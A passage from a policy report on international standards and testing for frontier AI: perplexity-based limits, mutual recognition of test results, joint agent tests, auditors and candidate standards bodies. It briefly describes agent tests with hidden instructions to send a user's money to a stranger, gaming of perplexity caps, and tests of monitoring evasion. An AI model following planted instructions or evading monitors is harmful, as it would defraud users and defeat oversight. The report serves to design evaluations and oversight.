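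A larger weakness is that a government might choose no number. Its companies would test their models, publish the results and carry on whatever the results were. The standard could contain a default that applied unless a government set another number. This would most help small countries without experts in AI testing, since they could copy the standard and have a complete rule. But the committee would have to agree on the default, and would face a milder version of the argument it had tried to avoid.

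### A register that changes without a vote

The other compromise is a short standard that points to a separate register of current tests and thresholds. ISO's standard for currency codes works this way. When a country changes its currency, a maintenance agency updates the list without ISO's members voting on a new edition.

A register would suit tests that quickly become obsolete. If models saturated a virology exam in March, the register's keeper could replace it in April. The new exam would apply on the same day in every country whose law referred to the register, avoiding the delays that occur when national bodies adopt amendments at different speeds.

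Safety thresholds would be harder to update through a register than currency codes, because a changed threshold could stop a product launch, while nobody loses money when a new currency code appears. Many legal systems also don't let a private list change the law automatically. American federal regulations, for example, may incorporate only the specific edition of a document that officials have approved. The European Commission checks the text of a standard before giving it legal effect, so it would not have checked entries added later. In a trade dispute, it would be unclear whether a number in the register was part of the international standard.

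Governments could keep control by approving each entry, though this would cause some delay. The AI Act has a limited version of this arrangement: the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act, but Parliament and the Council can object. An international register could sensibly let its keeper replace a leaked test immediately but require a government decision to change a threshold. The keeper would have to run the old and new tests on the same models, so that a harder test did not loosen the rule unnoticed.

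Entries should also expire. If nobody renewed a test after a year, developers would have to treat their models as above the threshold until a replacement arrived. Without a rule like this, companies would benefit whenever the keeper was late renewing or replacing tests.

The two designs fit together reasonably well if the standard sets the method, the register lists the tasks and national law sets the numerical threshold. A developer would have to read three documents to learn its duty, which is more complicated than a single international threshold, but the arrangement is more likely to survive both a change of government and a new generation of models.

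### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something closer to a single threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity as a common metric and a basis for shared safety standards. He wanted them to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross any of them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

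Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows it a passage and records the probability, *p*, that it gave to each token that actually came next. The logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call the loss, is the average surprise:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

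Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. The main attraction of the idea is that perplexity might reveal a general advance, whereas a biological test can only find the danger its designers thought of. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports his view that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress could then outpace monitoring and safety.

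OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It said that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, a piece with the same title). Downes, a Canadian researcher on learning technology, thought this amounted to having no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that moves only after a developer has demonstrated its safeguards can still stop that developer for a long time. But OpenAI has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

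The measurement itself would be fairly easy to standardise. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. In a hypothetical case where lower scores are better, one model divides 1,000 words into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while another divides them into 1,700 and scores 0.65. The second model looks better per token, but the first is the better predictor because it scores 1.04 per word and the second scores about 1.11. A standard could require scores per word or per character on the same passages for every model, with an independent body keeping the passages out of the training data.

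How well perplexity indicates danger is a harder question. It describes a model after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, but before developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that has three drawbacks when used as a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

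Kaplan's figures, which Faisal reports, show that loss is an unreliable guide to a model's capability. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining could push companies towards smaller models with heavier later training, which might be less safe.

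In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. He estimated how fast capabilities rose at fixed perplexity across 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They gained 6.9 points a year on a capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That may still be worthwhile, particularly if the purpose is to gain time for safety research.

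Even in prediction, a lower perplexity does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this mathematically. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, one model might give each correct answer a 51% chance and get all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.67. Another might give the correct answer a 99% chance on eight questions and 30% on the other two. It would get only eight right, but its log-perplexity would be lower, at 0.25, because the measure improves with confidence in the correct answer.

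Companies could also cheat a cap by making their models' scores look worse. Ivanov points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would be easy to worsen the score without losing any important ability. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, although he agreed that deliberately worsening the score on a known set of texts would be trivial. An inspector would need access to the training process as well as the score.

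Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The post still welcomes the figures as one measure among several, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calling perplexity a natural metric to track and limit.

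Kaplan would combine an index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they bring back the problems of elicitation, saturation and noise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a simpler rule that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. A committee could write that rule in a paragraph, but an auditor would still have to check which models the company's researchers were using.

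Perplexity would be more useful as a trigger for further testing than as a limit. If a model scored below an agreed figure, its developer would have to run the slower and more expensive tests, just as 10^25 operations trigger duties under the AI Act. A high perplexity could not exempt a developer from testing, because o3 would have passed. Testing would also need a second trigger based on the finished model, and governments would still have to decide which results should stop a model's development.

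## Whether one country's test results would be accepted in another

Two governments can adopt the same test and threshold and still make a developer go through the test twice. In the earlier uplift trial, clearing a harmless model took about 500 volunteers for five days each, or 2,500 days of work. If ten countries each required a trial by their own laboratory, the total would be 25,000 days, and the results could differ from one country to another.

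A common standard saves this effort only if the other nine governments accept the test result from the tenth. Manufacturers of ordinary products have long had ways to arrange such acceptance.

### How a kettle's test report crosses a border

When a Malaysian company wants to sell an electric kettle in several countries, five kinds of institution help it use one test report for all of them.

1. National measurement institutes keep the references for units such as the volt and recognise one another's calibrations, so instruments in different countries agree.
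2. A laboratory tests the kettle against the IEC standard.
3. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment and sound methods.
4. Accreditation bodies in other countries review that body's work and treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own.
5. A certifier in the importing country accepts the laboratory's report and certifies the kettle without testing it again.

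The OECD's 2016 study of international regulatory cooperation (IRC), *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, describes the networks behind these steps. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation had 90 full members from 87 countries, and a sister organisation for certifiers had 74 members. Under the IEC's own scheme for electrical products, certifiers in 57 participating members accept one another's test reports.

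Where the law requires approval, governments can also sign a mutual recognition agreement. A laboratory in the exporting country may then test products against the importing country's rules, and the importing country lets them in without further tests. Neither government has to change its rules or accept that the other's are as good. Each keeps checking products on the market and can challenge a foreign laboratory whose work looks poor.

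A manufacturer might still look for the most lenient laboratory. To guard against this, the EU allows only one accreditation body per country. Certifiers still compete for customers, but accreditation bodies can't win business by lowering the standard for certifiers.

### The transatlantic agreement of 1998

The United States and European Community's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) has annexes for six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Negotiations took four years, and business leaders on both sides pushed hard for the agreement.

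Only the annexes on telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and boats came into operation, and they covered about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had foreseen. The boats annex lapsed in 2006 after the EU added rules on emissions and energy efficiency. The annexes on electrical safety, medicines and medical devices failed.

The OECD traces the failures mainly to two American agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Both had long done their own checks, and neither wanted to give up control for a trade agreement. In the EU, the Commission handled both trade policy and product rules, so it had no comparable agency to persuade. Mistrust in the joint committees also contributed. The two sides revived the annex on medicines in 2017, and by 2019, 21 years after the original agreement, the FDA had recognised the drug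 inspectorates of every EU member state.

Mutual recognition was therefore easiest to achieve for low-risk products, where it was least useful. *Transatlantic MRAs* notes that companies making these products often had cheaper and faster ways to get them certified. Regulators of high-risk products wanted to do their own checks, and some consumer groups agreed with them. In its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), the TACD, an alliance of American and European consumer organisations, opposed such agreements in sensitive areas of public health, safety or the environment.

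Testing whether an AI model can help with biological weapons is much more like testing medicines than testing telephones, which suggests that countries would take a long time to accept each other's results. But the OECD expects recognition to be easier for new technologies than for sectors with entrenched regulators, and no country yet has an entrenched AI regulator.

Duplicate tests also have some value. If two laboratories work independently and each misses a dangerous capability one time in five, both will miss it one time in 25. Two laboratories will also raise more false alarms, but a government might reasonably pay for a second test of a model that could help to cause mass deaths. Recognizing another country's results removes that second test, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

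### Who could test a frontier model

A laboratory can buy a kettle in a shop and test it, but some tests of a frontier model require the developer's help. To measure what the model can do, testers need a version with its refusals switched off, which only the developer can supply unless the weights are public. To find out whether the safeguards work, they need the version that customers use. A regulator in Brasília can therefore check the safeguards itself by opening an account, but it has to rely on someone else's findings about the model's capabilities.

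The developer has the best access to its model and could declare that the model complies, as makers of many low-risk products do. The OECD lists conditions that make such declarations credible, including checks on products on the market, liability for harm and heavy penalties for false claims. Most countries have few of these for frontier AI.

Private evaluators are more independent, but they usually need the developer's permission to test and often its money. An accreditation body could assess them against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. But it would have trouble judging their methods while experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. It would also need a reference model with fixed weights to compare laboratories.

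Government institutes can handle secrets and don't depend on fees from developers, but their results may be the hardest to share. An American executive order from June 2026 set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access to the models it designates before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations first.

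That would make the American process more reliable, but it would not help a foreign government much, because that government could learn the result but not see the test. Close allies might accept a result on those terms. China presumably would not, and the United States would not accept a Chinese result that way either.

### A certificate for last month's model

If a laboratory spends six weeks on an uplift trial while the developer updates its model every week, customers will be using a version six updates newer by the time the report comes out. Customers in two countries can also get noticeably different performance from the same version, because one cloud provider may limit how much text the model can take in and another may store its weights less precisely to save money.

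The report therefore has to state exactly which version the laboratory tested, from which provider, with which settings and tools, and whether the safeguards were on. These details would establish what the certificate covers, but developers will not repeat a six-week trial every week.

A low-cost automated test could indicate when to repeat the trial. The laboratory would run the test on the certified model, and the developer would run it again after each update. If the score moved by more than an agreed margin, the certificate would lapse until a new trial. The comparison would always be with the certified version, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed. This works only if the test's scores track the danger, so a regulator would also want a fresh trial once or twice a year, whatever the scores.

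Developers in Illinois will have to publish a report before they deploy a "substantially modified" frontier model, and an agreed margin would make that term measurable. If each country chose its own margin, the same certificate could lapse in Japan but remain valid in Brazil.

### Three joint tests

Government institutes have begun to check how closely their results agree. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in December 2025 and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member.

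In the first exercise, a pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested a model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and members compared how differences in method affected the results. The second exercise looked at whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

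The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. All of the network's ten members except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and web search. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A model passed if it behaved safely, but it could also fail a harmless task by refusing to help. Native speakers and two other models judged each attempt.

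The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one 23%. Disagreements between the human and AI judges matter more for mutual recognition. One AI judge differed from the humans on 15% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. If an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, the humans counted that as a failure, but an AI judge might pass it because the agent had not finished. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a country that relied on an AI judge in one of those languages could get much less reliable results than one that tested in English.

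The human judges sometimes disagreed too, including over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two governments could easily answer that question differently under their own privacy laws, and accrediting their laboratories would not make the laboratories agree.

The United Kingdom, the EU and Australia ran the second part, on cyberattacks. They gave two open models 119 hacking exercises from two existing collections. They started with the same settings (ten attempts per exercise, the same tools and the same limit on how much text the model could process), then varied the settings one at a time.

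Most changes made little difference. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect, though making one model's answers more random lowered its score. The collection the exercises came from mattered by far the most. In the easier collection, one model solved 45 of the 79 exercises on some attempts but not others, so a laboratory that tried each exercise once could have reported a quite different list of what the model could do. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

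A common method may work even if laboratories do not match every setting. But if governments choose their own tasks, two countries could follow the same procedure and still get scores that cannot be compared.

The exercise was small, and the first part ran each combination of model and language only once. Seah and colleagues say it was meant to improve methods, not to rank models. No government had to let a model onto its market, or keep one off, because of another member's result, which would be a much harder test of trust.

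### The network's first common guidance

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have software, often another model, mark the answers.

The guidance sensibly recommends that laboratories always mark answers with the same criteria and the same graders. Prompts need not always be the same, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a laboratory may adapt its prompts to each, but it should do so on one set of questions and report the score on another. As a starting point, it could use 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keep the rest unseen until the end.

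Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the test code and the settings. Before the main run, they should compare a few results with published scores, in case a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. A laboratory abroad could use this information to repeat the test or at least find out why its own result differed.

The guidance doesn't cover most of the tests in this report. It excludes trials of how much a model helps people, tests of safeguards, and tests of agents, although many of its practices also apply to agents. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that members will next work on further guidance, particularly for agents.

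Evaluators can't always share full records. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's essay in the same series, recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI's summary of the essay, they should still withhold sensitive material such as biological and cyber datasets.

The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. That may be an advantage, because a government can accept another country's measurements and still decide for itself what they mean.

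A country could accept another's test results without a treaty. The OECD notes that governments sometimes accept foreign results unilaterally, which suits countries that lack their own laboratories. A small country could announce that it will accept reports from two or three named institutes. This is probably the quickest way for most of the world to get any independent testing, although the small country would have no say in how the institutes work.

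### Auditors without an agreed standard

American lawmakers and officials have turned to auditors, who check a company's records and controls but don't necessarily test its models. A law that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to be audited every year from 2028.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit rules in Illinois's law. The auditor must employ or contract people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the outcome. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises without taking notes. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with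 the law, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors because few accountants or AI safety researchers know both fields.

An earlier draft of the bill said less about who could be an auditor. The Republican leader in the state senate complained that it would not rule out his next-door neighbour, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added rules on auditors, but TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

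The industry has a point. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, auditing standards cover how to gather evidence, and separate accounting standards define what correct accounts look like. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the accounting standards, so an Illinois auditor will mostly have to compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework.

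The White House has set a much earlier date, 31 December 2026, for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire outside safety auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies' standards for internal controls are due in January, so the auditors may start work before there are written standards to check against. The deadline is part of a wider accord between the companies and the Trump administration, which is nonbinding, according to the Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

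Several existing texts could fill part of the gap.

| Text | What an auditor could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company manages AI in an orderly way | How dangerous a model may be |
| The developer's own framework | Whether the company kept its promises | Whether the promises were good enough |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Whether a signatory followed the Code's process | Where each company sets its risk tiers |
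| The network's guidance | Whether automated tests were sound and well recorded | Agents, uplift trials and what the scores mean |

An auditor could combine all four texts, and a good one probably will. But two auditors could combine them differently and reach different conclusions about the same company, and a regulator in Tokyo or Brussels would have no simple way to tell which auditor was stricter. Only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established system of accredited certifiers, and it covers dangerous capabilities the least of the four.

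*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems worked less well when any of four elements was weak: a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Illinois will have verification and fines of up to $3 million, but developers will largely set their own requirements. The White House has so far obtained a promise of verification.

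Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules that its officials consider equivalent to its own. Latham & Watkins describes no similar provision for foreign rules, so a developer audited in Europe will probably need a second audit in Illinois. The six companies' auditors will have been working for a year by then, and the checklists they draw up this winter could well become the "best practices" that the Illinois law mentions.

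## Which body could write the standard, and how fast

The auditors that Illinois and the White House want will need a standard to check developers against. Four bodies are serious candidates to write it, and the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Speed | Expertise in frontier models | Legitimacy abroad | Standing in trade law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and the IEC, through SC 42 | Up to three years or more, less for lesser documents | Patchy | High | Strong |
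| The network of government institutes | About 20 months for its first guidance | High | Good among allies, doubtful in China | Weak unless any country can join |
| A US-led effort | A few months for rules on internal controls, unknown for the rest | High | Doubtful in China, mixed elsewhere | Weak unless any country can join |
| The developers' own authority | Potentially months | Very high | Low | Very weak |

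ISO and the IEC are probably the slowest of the four, but only their text would clearly count as an international standard in a trade dispute.

### Quicker documents from ISO and the IEC

Suppose SC 42 put a frontier testing standard to a proposal vote in January 2027. Voting takes about three months, and the committee then has 36 months to reach the approval stage. After the final vote, the standard might come out in mid-2030, and European standards bodies would have until about the end of that year to republish it. A committee with a good first draft can finish much sooner, but a standard on dangerous capabilities would probably attract more objections than most.

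ISO also has three lesser types of document that take less time to produce than a full standard. The table compares all four under ISO's long-standing rules.

| Document | Who approves it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | No limit, with a review every five years |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of the P-members voting | No fixed limit, with a review after three years |
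| Publicly available specification | More than half of the P-members voting | Six years at most |
| International workshop agreement | The participants in a workshop that anyone may join | Six years at most |

The quicker documents need agreement from fewer countries. If 40 P-members vote on a publicly available specification, it can pass by 21 to 19, and countries outside the committee have no say. Codex adopted its ractopamine limits by a similarly narrow margin, and the losing side kept its bans. A safety threshold that passed this way would be unlikely to take effect in many countries.

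A document written quickly can still work well as a trial. In January 2019 ISO published a specification on driver-assistance systems that cause danger without any part failing, for example because a camera misreads the road. It covered only the lower levels of automation. Carmakers used it for three years, and in 2022 ISO replaced it with a full standard that covered the higher levels too.

Workshop agreements can be even faster. More than 1,200 people helped ISO write guidelines on net-zero emissions in less than a year, in time for the UN climate conference of November 2022. But no country had voted for the guidelines, and ISO later began slower work on a full standard.

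Governments could also use ISO's quicker documents in trade disputes against countries with stricter rules. Under *EC–Sardines*, a standard can count as a relevant international standard without consensus, so a government could argue that a specification approved by 21 votes to 19 qualifies. The defending country would reply that ISO distinguishes these documents from International Standards. The safest course would be to use them for test methods and leave the thresholds out.

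### China's seat in SC 42

China has one vote among SC 42's 49 participating members, the same as Ireland or Singapore. But a country can send many experts to the working groups that write the drafts, so China's influence depends more on how much work its experts do than on its vote.

China has reportedly led 78 international AI standards. That figure almost certainly includes work at organisations other than SC 42, probably including the ITU, because the subcommittee had only 101 documents published or under way in September 2025 and experts from many countries lead them. It may also include unfinished projects. Leading a standard usually means proposing or editing it, which gives a country influence over the text but no control of the vote.

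American officials and companies have long been wary of China's role in standards. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, cites concerns that the Chinese government has tried to manipulate international organisations and has used its Belt and Road investment programme to win support for standards that favour it. Critics also accuse the ITU of letting through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part in it. Fort considers ISO and the IEC more promising for AI because they are independent of governments and have got rivals to work together on technical questions.

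China has its own reason to prefer standards from SC 42, which is the only one of the four candidate bodies where it already has a seat.

### What the government institutes could write

Fort compares three groups of countries that could write frontier safety standards and rates each on responsiveness (how fast it could write and revise a text), legitimacy and expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
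|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that first signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The reasoning is that countries with similar attitudes to risk can agree on a threshold, while rivals should start with procedures that build trust. The like-minded countries would work through their AI safety institutes and could later submit their texts to SC 42. Within SC 42, the institutes would advise their national standards bodies and nominate experts to working groups.

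Two of these ratings look less convincing now. The first group is supposed to be quick because its members think alike, but the United States sat out the network's 2025 joint tests of AI agents. SC 42 also has better access to expertise than a "low" rating suggests. Singapore has given it a testing project that draws on the institutes' joint exercises, and OpenAI takes part in its work. (Relying on companies for expertise has its own dangers, which the next section covers.)

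The institutes may not be much faster than ISO either. Their network, which governments launched in November 2024, took about 20 months to complete its first guidance. That guidance left out the harder subjects of uplift trials and AI agents.

The UK's AI Security Institute set out a wider plan on 12 October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The plan followed the prime minister's promise, in a speech at the United Nations, to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. It wants to work with developers and others to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It is not seeking to make any of this mandatory.

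A day later, Britain and Canada agreed to work together on technical standards and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This is a modest start because it involves only two institutes, but it should be easier to coordinate than an agreement among ten.

The British institute's main strength is that it has tested models before release for three years and found dozens of vulnerabilities. But it can't compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that this arrangement has come under threat. It would therefore find it hard to write a standard that developers strongly disliked.

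### OpenAI's proposal for an American lead

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI asks the United States to lead other countries in developing global standards for frontier models. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

The standards could cover three areas, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*:

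- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a company is done by AI on its own
- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

The work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, together with national industry bodies and the safety institutes of ten other countries, which do not include China. OpenAI wants the standards not to favour any particular company, country or business model.

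Under the proposal, the standards would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. This makes the plan easier for governments to accept, and most international standards already work this way. But OpenAI also cites aviation as a precedent, and ICAO's standards matter because governments license aircraft and can refuse foreign ones.

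In July, Sam Altman called for a US-led international forum that would set accepted standards and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This would create a stronger incentive to comply, because losing access to the best models would be a serious penalty, much like losing flights to American airports. The forum would also give the United States and the few companies that own the models great power over everyone else, which many governments would resist.

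Even if the September proposal succeeded, it would leave out much of what a frontier standard needs. Its three areas mostly concern how developers conduct research and report problems. It would not set a limit on how much help a company's model may give an amateur biologist.

The part on incidents has the best chance of reaching China. In the days before OpenAI published its proposal, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, expected industry recommendations to heavily inform the American approach. To warn each other, the two governments would need to roughly agree on what counts as a serious incident, and SC 42's draft reporting format already gives them some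 common fields.

### The White House accord

The six American companies' promise to hire auditors implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had also agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of the year. Their minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

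If the companies meet that date, the accord will have a text four months after the signing. ISO could not hold a proposal vote and write a working draft in that time. This speed is possible because few parties have to agree and because internal controls are processes, which are easier to write down than thresholds.

The text could also affect countries that don't adopt it. Some of the six companies sell the same models worldwide, so a control that applies during a model's development protects customers in Brazil as well as in the United States. But Brazil would have no say in the control and no right to complain if a company dropped it, and a Chinese developer would have no obligation to apply it.

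### A standards authority run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a faster and more ambitious body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

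The idea goes back to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially wanted the government involved. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI had already promised to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support".

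The authority would support outside tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. Illinois badly needs those qualifications. The authority would also turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, as CAISI already does. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests.

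FINRA is a good model in some ways, because it employs specialists and can change its rules faster than Congress can pass a law. But its authority comes from the state. American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve most of its rules. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the industry. No government would oversee the developers' body, and a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body's enforcement powers remain unspecified.

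The authority's membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors. Meta and Nvidia, the two companies whose leaders had objected to a regulator, have since joined the White House accord, so the accord may leave the authority with less to do.

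A body run by three American companies would fail trade law's test of openness. It could open its membership to standards bodies and developers everywhere, including Chinese ones, but it would then lose much of its speed. Unless it opened up, governments could ignore its rules without breaching the TBT Agreement's duty to use international standards.

### Drafting in a small group, adopting in a large one

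The obvious compromise is for a small expert group to write the text and for ISO and the IEC to adopt it afterwards. Under their fast-track procedure, a national body or a recognised organisation can submit a finished document, which goes straight to the enquiry vote.

Information security is an encouraging precedent. In the early 1990s the British government and a group of companies wrote a code of practice on protecting information. BSI published it as a British standard in 1995, and ISO and the IEC adopted it through the fast track in 2000. It grew into the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which companies around the world now use. China has published the main standards in the family as identical national standards, despite their British origin.

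Software companies have used a similar route. The Linux Foundation's SPDX format, which lists the components of a piece of software, became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. A foundation affiliate may submit specifications to ISO and the IEC's joint committee for a direct vote. The Linux Foundation also hosts the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to start. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI models and the products built on them. Its specifications might therefore reach an ISO vote much faster than a new SC 42 project would.

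Both texts had two advantages that a frontier threshold would lack. Organisations had already used them for years, and a country could adopt them without having to keep any product off its market.

The fast track went less smoothly when the text had commercial opponents. The specification for Microsoft's office document format ran to about 6,000 pages. Another standards body, Ecma, approved it in December 2006 and then submitted it to ISO and the IEC, although a rival format was already an ISO standard. Microsoft's format failed its first vote in September 2007. It passed the following spring after changes, but Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the process. ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals and published the standard in November 2008, almost two years after Ecma approved it.

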